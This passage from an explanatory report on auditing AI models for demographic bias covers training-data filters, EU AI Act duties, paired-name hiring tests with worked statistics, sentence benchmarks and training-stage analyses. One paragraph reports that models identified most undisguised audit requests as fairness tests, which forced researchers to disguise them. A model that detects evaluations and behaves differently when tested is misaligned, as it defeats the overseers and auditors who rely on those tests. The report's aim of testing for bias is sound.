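The team also used PMI to find the topics most typical of each combination of gender and race. They included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault or injury for Black men, and beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers for White women. An AI model had written a new description of every person for this test and could have added its own stereotypes. The researchers checked its descriptions and found few crime words and a generally positive tone. Several of the strongest associations, such as South Asians with the sport kabaddi, are unsurprising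 and do no obvious harm, so a person still has to judge which ones matter.

### Checking what the filters removed

Before pretraining, developers discard much of the raw web data, including pages in the wrong language, duplicates, abusive material and text that a program scores as low in quality. An auditor who has only the finished corpus can see that a group is scarce but cannot tell whether it was scarce on the web or was filtered out. Finding out requires the data from before and after filtering, to calculate what share of each group's text was kept.

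Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 pages in standard English and 500 in African American English. A filter keeps 6,000 (60 per cent) of the standard English pages and 150 (30 per cent) of the African American English pages. The dialect's share of the corpus falls from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent, although nobody intended to remove it.

The best-known real case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl. They deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. A page of sexual-health advice for gay men can easily contain such a word. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues, which found that the filter removed mentions of marginalised identities more often than others. The filter also removed a disproportionate amount of African American English.

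Many later developers rely on classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to text they consider good, typically Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports a test of the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. The researchers ran it on articles from US high school newspapers and matched the articles with public data on each school's area. The filter favoured articles from larger schools and from schools in cities, better-educated areas and areas with more expensive homes. All the articles came from one type of publication, so differences between types, such as news and private blogs, cannot explain the result. However, the data describe areas rather than individual students, so a poor student at a school in a rich district counts as rich.

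*AboutMe* (2024) examines ten filters for quality and for English, using web pages on which people describe themselves. Removal rates differed by topic and by the region the writers came from, according to *Who's in and who's out?*. Self-descriptions help identify who wrote a text, whereas a search for identity words finds only whom the text is about.

A filter can also seem to penalise a dialect when it is penalising a type of text. If most of the African American English on the web consisted of song lyrics, a filter that removes short, repetitive lines would also remove much of the dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which concludes that the dialect is often scarce and misrepresented in open corpora, addresses this by running 16 filters on ordinary web text in the dialect and in mainstream English, and on a controlled set of dialogues, hip-hop lyrics and social media posts. The controlled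 set allows a separate comparison for each type of source.

LAION-400M shows the limits of auditing a finished dataset. Its makers had already removed image-caption pairs that seemed mismatched, along with duplicates and low-quality entries, so Girrbach's group could label only the pairs that remained. If the filter judged captions less reliably for pictures from some countries, the resulting gap would appear in the group's counts, but the counts would not show its cause.

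### Corpora that outsiders cannot see

Every step so far requires access to the training data, which the developers of most leading models do not publish. *AboutMe* notes that descriptions of how developers prepared a corpus are "sometimes too vague or non-existent to allow for exact replication". Secrecy benefits developers commercially, since a full list of sources would help competitors and anyone considering a copyright claim.

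Common Crawl is public, but it is a poor substitute for a developer's own corpus, because the developer may keep very different fractions of it for different languages. Apertus's developers, who publish their method, kept only the best-scoring 10 or 33 per cent of documents in 20 major languages and sampled the others at random. A large part of the data may also not come from the web. Wilson and colleagues cite Phi-4, a Microsoft language model pretrained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, around 40 per cent of which were generated by AI systems.

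For the same reason, LAION-400M's figures of 42 per cent men and 35 per cent women apply only to that dataset. They are a guide to what to look for in a commercial image generator's training data, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its figures are better or worse.

### What EU law requires of training data

For high-risk systems built by training a model, the European Union's AI Act makes the provider responsible for checking the data. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must take account of the place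 and setting of that use. In effect, the provider must have a reference population to compare the data with.

The provider must also record where the data came from and identify any gaps. It must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against any it finds. The Act's preamble applies the quality standard to labels as well (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*). Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and whether a gap of five points is acceptable depends on the system's purpose.

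Labelling people by race or religion normally conflicts with EU data protection law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, adds an exception in Article 4a. A provider may process such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The amendment also gives this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI, but does not oblige them to check for bias.

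The high-risk uses are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. They include:

- recruitment, including targeted job advertisements and the filtering of applications
- decisions on promotion and dismissal
- assessment of a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- police assessments of the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, where these do not rest solely on profiling
- help for courts in researching and applying the law

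A listed system can be excluded from the category if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. Private letting is not on the list, so software that ranks tenants, like the chatbot used by Yusuf's letting agent, would probably fall into the category only if it also assessed their creditworthiness.

None of these data duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late and the amending regulation postponed the duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have separate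 rules that have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It is less clear how far Article 10 covers the pretraining corpus when a recruitment product runs on another company's model, because the product's provider may never have seen that corpus.

The Act does not require providers to make their training data public. National bodies that enforce equality law can request documentation through the authority that supervises the AI market when they need it for their work. Complaining to such a body may therefore be a rejected applicant's best way to get evidence about the data, but providers of hiring and credit systems have little obligation to produce that evidence before December 2027.

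## Testing a model's outputs for discrimination

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test its answers for discrimination, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. An auditor can begin by submitting the same application under two names, such as Amina Yusuf and Daniel Clarke. One changed answer proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same request. In a sound test, the auditor decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then repeats the comparison many times.

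Researchers mainly use sentence comparisons, questions with missing evidence, paired tests of decisions, and counts over many open-ended texts or pictures.

### Sentence and question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Two well-known ones, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, measure which sentences a language model treats as more probable. An invented item in the style of CrowS-Pairs would be:

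- "She failed the physics exam because girls are bad at maths."
- "He failed the physics exam because boys are bad at maths."

The software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words the two sentences share, so that neither sentence scores higher merely because it contains a common word such as "she" or "boys". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and 50 per cent counts as unbiased. StereoSet adds an unrelated option to each item to check that the model has a basic command of the language.

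These benchmarks suit base models because they pick up associations left by pretraining. They are less informative about a finished chatbot, which may give the stereotyped sentence in a pair a higher probability but never write either sentence. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities needed for scoring. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent, but so would one with strong stereotypes in half the pairs and strong reverse stereotypes in the other half. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a study of hiring by language models, cites a 2021 review that found unstated assumptions in four bias benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

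The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests what a model answers when it lacks evidence. An item might read: "A Polish tenant and an English tenant share a flat. Who stopped paying the rent?" The options are the Polish tenant, the English tenant and "not enough information", and only the last is correct. A second version adds that the English tenant lost his job and missed two payments, so the model should name him. Without this second version, a model that always answered "not enough information" would get full marks.

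Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" in 98 per cent of the questions with missing evidence. That is a good result, but the model was allowed to decline to choose, an option it would not have if a letting agent asked it to shortlist six of 40 applicants.

### Paired tests of decisions

A paired test resembles a real decision more closely. The auditor makes two versions of an application that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and has the model decide on each version separately. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent matched applications to employers.

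Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés twice each, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B. The (invented) results are:

| | Advanced under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced under name A** | 440 | 60 |
| **Rejected under name A** | 30 | 470 |

The model advanced 500 résumés (50 per cent) under the A names and 470 (47 per cent) under the B names. The gap is 3 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.94.

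McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It ignores the 910 pairs in which both copies had the same outcome, because they reveal no preference. If names made no difference, the other 90 pairs would split about 45 to 45. They split 60 to 30, and the statistic is

(|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) = 841 / 90 ≈ 9.3

The 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 such tests (p ≈ 0.002), so the gap is statistically significant.

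US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for employers' selection procedures. It flags a procedure if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 94 per cent, so the model passes.

Conversely, a small test can fail the four-fifths rule without showing a statistically significant gap. Suppose the auditor submits only 50 résumés, and the model advances both copies of 12, only the A copy of 8, only the B copy of 2 and neither copy of 28. The rates are 40 per cent for A and 28 per cent for B, a ratio of 0.70, which fails the rule. But McNemar's statistic is only 2.5 (p ≈ 0.11), so the gap could well be due to chance. The auditor should test more pairs before alleging discrimination.

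The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. A gap of 3 percentage points between two groups' selection rates gives a ratio of 0.94 when the rates are 50 and 47 per cent, but 0.70 when they are 10 and 7 per cent. This is one reason not to apply a single threshold to a general-purpose model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) does not prescribe the 80 per cent rule for such systems, because developers cannot foresee every task people will use them for.

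The four-fifths rule was meant for an employer's real applicants, who differ in much more than their names, so a low ratio points to possible disparate impact. In a paired test, the applications differ only in the name, so even a ratio of 0.94 is evidence that the name changed some decisions, which points to disparate treatment. Passing the four-fifths rule does not excuse disparate treatment. A model could also ignore names completely and still fail the rule on real applicants because it marks down applicants with career gaps. An employer therefore needs both the paired test and the selection rates of its actual applicants.

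Some of the 90 changed decisions may be random variation, so 90 is not a count of victims. The auditor can estimate this variation by submitting the same résumé twice under the same name. Keita's group included a repeat baseline of this kind. Random changes can inflate the total, but they should favour each group about equally, so they do not explain the 60 to 30 split.

A yes-or-no decision may also be too coarse to reveal a bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on résumés with qualifications removed. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 when three required qualifications were removed. When asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, it still shortlisted every version. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change a decision, changing the applicant's name probably won't either, although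 it might lower the score. An auditor should therefore record scores as well as decisions.

### Counting many open-ended outputs

Stories and pictures can't be scored as pass or fail, so the auditor gives the model the same neutral prompt many times and counts how many people from each group appear, as Gadhia's group did with life stories of workers.

The count needs a margin of error. If 30 of 100 pictures of "a doctor" show women, the model's long-run share probably lies between 21 and 39 per cent. With 300 out of 1,000, the range narrows to 27 to 33 per cent. These ranges don't include labelling errors, which affect generated pictures just as they affect a training corpus.

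Counting also requires the auditor to guess which prompts matter. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a way to automate the search for them. Software generates open-ended questions that differ only in an attribute such as sex, and a second language model scores the answers for bias that the user did not ask for and that is irrelevant to the question. The software then varies the questions that elicited the most bias. For sex, the search arrived at questions about parental care. This method can find problems that nobody had listed, but it looks for the worst cases, so its results do not show how often ordinary users encounter these problems. The judging model may also be biased, which would distort the scores.

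Counting how many people from each group appear in a model's images misses some faults. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, mentions prompts such as "boy feeding woman" that produced a woman feeding a boy. Both scenes contain one boy and one woman, so a count would find nothing wrong. In another case, a system refused to draw "a person with bipolar disorder". Auditors who drop refusals from their sample will not notice when a system refuses prompts about one particular group.

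### Choosing a yardstick for generated pictures

Counts of generated pictures, like counts of a corpus, need a reference. The usual choices are equal shares, labour statistics and the training data. In an invented example, a generator draws 200 pictures of "a lawyer" and 80 of them (40 per cent) show women, with a margin of error of about 7 points:

| Yardstick | Expected share of women | Difference | Verdict |
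|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −10 points | Too few women |
| Labour statistics | 42% | −2 points | No detectable skew |
| Training data | 30% | +10 points | Less skewed than the data |

Each verdict follows correctly from the same 80 pictures, but each comparison serves a different purpose. Equal shares suit a picture for a careers leaflet meant to suggest that the job is open to everyone. Labour statistics suit a user who wants a realistic crowd of lawyers, although the auditor must still pick a country and a year. Training data suit an engineer checking whether the model has amplified a skew, but matching them doesn't show that the model is fair if the data are themselves skewed.

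Smith and colleagues cite a study in which women made up about 10 per cent of the people generated for "engineer", compared with 25 per cent in the training data. The generated share was 40 percentage points below an equal share. By subtraction, the training data account for 25 of those points, and the other 15 arose somewhere between the data and the images. The same survey cites a comparison with US workforce statistics in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within 5 points of the real figures.

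Some prompts have no suitable statistic to compare the pictures with. No labour survey covers "a beautiful person", and arrest figures for "a person stealing" would reflect whom the police arrest as well as who steals. Equal shares are harder to define when there are more than two groups. With seven racial categories, each would get about 14 per cent of the pictures, whatever its share of any country's population.

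To pass or fail a model, an auditor needs both an ideal to compare its outputs with and a limit on how far they may differ from it. Smith's group found that many studies measure the distance from an ideal without stating what distance is acceptable. The auditor should set the limit, say 5 points, before generating any outputs, and then check that the sample is large enough to apply it. The 200 pictures of lawyers are too few because their margin of error is wider than 5 points. About 1,500 would reduce the margin to 2.5 points.

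### Order, wording and format

How an auditor asks a question can matter as much as which group is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, fixing their main test before collecting data. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications together.

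None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the first application in a list of four gained 0.11 places in the ranking. This gain was 0.094 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The range estimated for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data do not establish that order matters more than demographics. Still, because position affects ranking, an audit that always lists one group first could report a position effect as demographic bias.

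Other models show much stronger order effects, and not always in the same direction. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested small, older models on which of two names fitted a sentence better. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second, and order affected their choices more than gender, age or race did. Roy and colleagues found the reverse with pairs of résumés. All four of their models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. Since the direction varies, an auditor cannot apply a standard correction. It is safer to show every order, or at least to put each group in each position equally often.

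The evidence on whether a prompt's wording changes the results is mixed. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptance rate shifted across 820 versions of a prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two rewordings of their rating instruction, in hiring only. At first, one seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. This happened because their schedule had given the Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. An auditor should try several wordings and check each time that the groups have equally good applications.

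Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether the format can reverse a result. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority claimants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. The new study did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or medicine. Its estimates ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier one in hiring, but were too imprecise to do so in lending and medicine.

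Asking models to rank applications that differed only in the name was useless as a test when the instructions allowed ties, because the models tied them all. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked to explain the purpose of the request in their own words, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of cases, for race and hobbies alike. The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. The models then described only 2 per cent of the requests as fairness tests.

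Even that check depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five possible answers, the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised requests, but also for 74 per cent of requests with no demographic contrast.

An audit that reports no discrimination should state the smallest effect it could have found, because a test can miss real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their test could detect by adding artificial disparities to the medical rankings. The analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably tell a disparity of 0.10 from zero.

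### Names and the choice of output

Besides race and sex, names suggest education, income and citizenship, according to research cited by Keita and colleagues. If an auditor compares upper-class white names with working-class Black names, a gap in the model's outputs could reflect class, race or both. One remedy is to include names of different social standing within each group. Using many names also helps, because a result based on two or three may reflect associations peculiar to them. Keita's group used at least 670 full names for each racial group, and Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first and last names across eight combinations of race and sex. But using more names does not separate the effects of class and race if the groups' names differ systematically in status.

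Adding more signals makes an application more realistic but the results harder to interpret. In the main test by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions of a résumé differed in name, pronouns and descriptive words such as "technical" and "understanding". They ran a separate experiment with the same descriptive words in both versions to isolate the effect of the name, title and pronouns.

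Their study also shows why an audit should test more than one kind of output. Five models estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version. The salary estimates were consistently higher for men, while the job lists differed only slightly, with somewhat more managerial jobs for men. The recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for drive and competence, largely because the résumés did. An auditor who looked only at the job lists would have found little difference between men and women, but an employer might use all three outputs for the same applicant.

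### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

Bai and colleagues took the models' good benchmark results as their starting point. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with social groups. The model receives a list of words and has to write one of two group labels after each. The score is

bias = (share of the first group's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the second group's words that fit it) − 1

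and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. In one test, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts subjects, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The researchers tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In the most extreme case, GPT-4 assigned eight pleasant words to "white" and eight unpleasant ones to "black", a score of 1. These labels are also colour words, which have long had figurative uses unrelated to people. The association was weaker but still present when the researchers used African or Arab names instead.

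To see whether such associations affect choices, Bai's group had the models assign people to roles. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap, but they allowed ties and used models of a different generation, so the two studies do not contradict each other. An employer who makes a model choose between people should test it on tasks that don't allow ties.

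Training that improves a model's explicit answers may not remove these associations. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that measures of explicit and implicit bias often diverge, and that efforts to remove explicit bias can leave implicit bias in place. An association doesn't necessarily cause harm, so finding one with the word test is a reason to run a paired test on the decision in question, but can't replace that test.

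### What developers report

Developers publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic still included BBQ in a June 2026 card, alongside tests of political bias and election integrity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the political test, which checks whether the model treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A good result on that test does not show whether the model discriminates by race or sex.

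Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like its earlier models on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Anthropic described the standard safety test results for Mythos 5.1, released in September, as mixed, but the decline it singled out was on harmful requests, not bias.

The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover subjects such as jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations and alignment. None of their headings mentions demographic bias or fairness. A chapter with another title could still include a bias test, but a buyer comparing the two companies' cards cannot simply look up the same test in both.

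Even a shared BBQ score would not separate good models well. GPT-4 had already reached 98 per cent on the questions with missing evidence, so later models can gain at most 2 points. These questions are still useful as a minimum check, since a new model that scored 80 per cent would clearly have a fault. An employer choosing between models that score 98 and 99 per cent would learn more from a paired test on its own vacancies, with the prompt and answer format its recruiters will use.

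## Finding out whether the training data caused the bias

A paired test can show that a chatbot marks down an application when the name on it changes from Daniel Clarke to Amina Yusuf, but not why. People usually suspect the pretraining corpus, but the same output could come from post-training, the letting agent's instructions or a record of earlier decisions.

Investigators can use three kinds of evidence. The weakest is a correlation between the corpus and the outputs, for example in how often women appear with each occupation. Testing copies of the model saved during training is more convincing because it shows when the bias appears and whether it follows patterns in the data. The best evidence comes from retraining the model with only the data changed. If the bias then changes by more than it does between repeated runs on the same data, the data caused the difference.

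### Comparing outputs with the corpus

Bias transfer is how well statistics of a training corpus predict the model's bias. Girrbach and colleagues measured it for gender, using their labels for the people in LAION-400M. They collected 3,710 words that can describe people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions containing it whose pictures show only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They then generated 100 pictures per word with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4, for a total of 742,000, and calculated the share of women among the generated pictures that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender. They compared the two shares only for words that occur at least 100 times in the dataset.

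A straight line fitted to the two sets of shares gave an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Because CLIP matches pictures with text instead of generating pictures, the researchers measured how much more closely it matches each word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which pictures they used, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M. They conclude that the data predict 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in these models.

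That percentage is easy to misread. The definition is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the share of women in the generated pictures for one word, ŷ is the share that the line predicts from the captions, and ȳ is the average over all words. An R² of 0.64 means that the squared errors add up to 36 per cent of what they would be if someone guessed the average every time. Single predictions can still be far off. If the shares for different words had a standard deviation of 25 points, the errors would have a standard deviation of 15.

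An R² of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64 per cent of stereotyped pictures come from the data, or that balanced captions would remove 64 per cent of the bias. R² doesn't measure amplification either. For example, four invented occupations might have 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent women in the captions. One generator draws 5, 35, 65 and 95 per cent women, which exaggerates every skew. Another draws 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent, which is 10 points below the captions each time. R² is 1 for both, because each set of results lies on a straight line when plotted against the captions.

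A high R² does not prove that the captions caused the bias. US labour statistics would also partly predict the share of women among generated nurses and mechanics, although nobody trained Stable Diffusion on them, because jobs, captions and pictures all reflect the same society. For Stable Diffusion, the counts also come from a related dataset rather than its own training data, which consisted of parts of the larger LAION-5B.

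Some of the unexplained 30 to 40 per cent may still come from the training data. A word can acquire a gender association through other words it often appears with, which a count of direct pairs misses. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions pair the words with people who are not white. When an audit finds that a group is scarce in the training data, the scarcity can make its effect impossible to measure. Both versions of Stable Diffusion date from 2022, so the figures may not hold for current generators, which can have different training data and far more post-training.

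Researchers can sometimes compare a text model's output with counts from the corpus it was trained on. In a study of OLMo 7B published in conference proceedings in May 2026, Thaler and colleagues sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the model's corpus. They looked for sentences that mention the occupation together with a gendered word such as "he" or "uncle". Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's output correlated strongly with these counts, whatever the prompt. But compared with the corpus, the share of women in the output was 15.7 percentage points lower in farming, fishing and forestry, 5.7 points lower in computing and mathematics, and 2.7 points higher in cleaning.

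### Following a model through training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, using CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. These benchmarks check whether a model gives stereotyped sentences a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, which has one billion parameters, the bias score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or about 6.8 per cent of pretraining, and then changed little. The larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the older Pythia 1B also acquired their bias early.

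To connect the scores with the data, the researchers measured word co-occurrence in samples of the corpora of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. One test item pairs a sentence calling Italy "full of lazy people" with the same sentence using "diligent" instead. For each item, they used pointwise mutual information to compare how strongly the group was associated with each adjective in the corpus. They then tested whether the model's preference between the sentences correlated with this difference in association, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was consistently positive on both benchmarks, and in OLMo 2 1B it persisted through post-training.

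This is better evidence than a correlation in a finished model. An untrained copy has the same architecture and is given the same test sentences but does not show the pattern, so the architecture and sentences alone cannot produce it. The early date is less informative than it looks, because the bias score rose at about the same time as the model's general command of language. Until a model can distinguish sense from nonsense, it has no stable preference between two sentences, so almost anything it learns from common word patterns would appear at about that point.

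The choice of benchmarks also limits the findings. Yahia and colleagues also considered BBQ, in which the model answers a question, but the early checkpoints often gave no valid answer. Their account of how bias develops is therefore based on sentence probabilities in models of at most 13 billion parameters. It provides little evidence about how the much larger commercial models come to shortlist one tenant over another.

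### Retraining on different data

The same team compared 25 one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection. The models differ in their data recipes but share their other training settings. Some recipes use different corpora, some leave out one source, and others filter for quality or mix two corpora.

The bias profiles of the 25 models were broadly similar, and changes to the data had no simple effect. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to the neutral 50 per cent on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10 per cent of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Mixing two corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, produced no steady trend on StereoSet:

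| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mixture | StereoSet score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

Before interpreting such differences, an investigator needs to know how much the score varies when the data stay the same. Training involves chance, because a random seed determines a model's starting weights, among other things. Yahia's group compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in their seed. The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

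On StereoSet, the ten overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. With that much random variation, the highest and lowest scores of five models trained on identical data would typically differ by about 2 points. The highest and lowest scores for the five mixtures in the table differ by 2.5 points, so much of the apparent effect of mixing may be chance. This comparison is rough because the seed runs used a smaller model.

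A bigger problem with treating the 25 recipes as a test of the data is that they all draw heavily on English web text. If every one of these corpora associates nurses with women, replacing one with another cannot show what a model would do without the association. A direct test would train several copies of a model on an ordinary corpus and several on a version of it with the association removed. The 25 recipes don't include such a pair, so their similar profiles don't show whether the data caused the bias.

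An experiment that changes only the fine-tuning data takes less compute. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, fine-tuned language models on partisan posts from US Twitter and found that the models took on the posts' biases. This shows that text can put a bias into a model, but not whether a particular bias in a finished product came from its pretraining corpus.

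### Apparent amplification

When outputs are more skewed than the training data, the model may not have added all of the extra skew. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) argues that much of this amplification in Stable Diffusion comes from differences between researchers' prompts and the training captions. People who write captions often mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", while researchers usually write only "a mechanic" in their prompts.

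Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 pictures of mechanics:

| Captions | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Gender not stated | 50 | 750 | 6% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A generator that draws 6 per cent women for "a mechanic" has not amplified the bias in its training data if women also make up 6 per cent of the training images with captions worded like that prompt. It only appears to have done so when compared with all the training images of mechanics, 20 per cent of which show women. Differences in caption wording could also explain part of the gap between real and generated engineers in the survey by Smith and colleagues.

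This argument attributes the bias to the captions rather than the model, but the captions are part of the training data, and a user who asks for a mechanic still gets almost only men. The argument does change what an engineer should look for. Text studies may have a similar mismatch between training text and prompts, since Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in all kinds of sentences about an occupation but gave the base model short, neutral openings to complete.

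### Changes in post-training

Post-training can reverse a skew that the base model took from its corpus. Thaler and colleagues found that in computing and mathematics, the share of women was 5.7 percentage points lower in the base model's output than in the corpus, Dolma, but 46.6 points higher in the final version's output. In installation and repair, the final version was only 7.1 points above the corpus. The fine-tuning examples do not obviously explain the rise. They were more balanced than Dolma, but 61 per cent of their gendered associations with occupations were still male. In the preference data, the preferred answers were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones, which may also have raised the share of women.

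The odds of a female character more than doubled when OLMo 3 was fine-tuned. Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million instructions with answers. Female words were 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, a difference much smaller than the change in the odds. The data also mentioned most of the 15 occupations mainly in connection with men, which should have lowered the odds. The researchers conclude that neither statistic accounts for the change.

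The fine-tuning data could still be the cause. A count of gendered nouns and pronouns misses characters' first names, for example, and the base model may already have associated certain kinds of story with women. Part of the rise may also come from the test, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions were instructed to write a story. The three post-trained versions all received the same instruction, but their odds have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the further rise after fine-tuning could be partly chance.

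Post-training can also increase the variety of stories about men more than that of stories about women. When the prompt stated the character's gender, stories about men after each stage were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content than the base model's. For women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after fine-tuning and not statistically significant after the two later stages. An audit that only counted how many characters were women would not detect this difference.

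Yahia and colleagues found much smaller changes in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. After post-training, the preference for stereotyped sentences about professions was 14.1 per cent stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7 per cent stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9 per cent weaker in Llama 3.2. The preference for stereotyped sentences about race weakened slightly in all three.

They also looked inside the models. First they added noise to the model's representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which disrupted its preference between the two sentences. Then they restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the preference came back:

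recovery = (restored − disrupted) / (original − disrupted)

A value of 1 means the state restored the whole preference, and 0 means it restored none. States copied from the base model into the post-trained version restored about as much of the preference as that version's own states did, and copying in the other direction worked equally well. Post-training had therefore left the underlying association largely in place.

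The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because a sentence benchmark and a story test measure different things. A model can write about women more often in every occupation and still give "she" a far lower probability after "carpenter" than after "secretary".

### Stereotypes about invented groups

Some stereotypes cannot come from the training data, because the groups they describe do not exist. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, their paper, lists 16 models, although Yildirim (2026) reports 15 in Gizmodo's *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*.

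In the game, the model advises the mayor of a fictional city. Over 40 rounds it fills jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each round has four applicants, one from each of four groups called the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the model gets no other information about them. It is told immediately whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, whatever their group.

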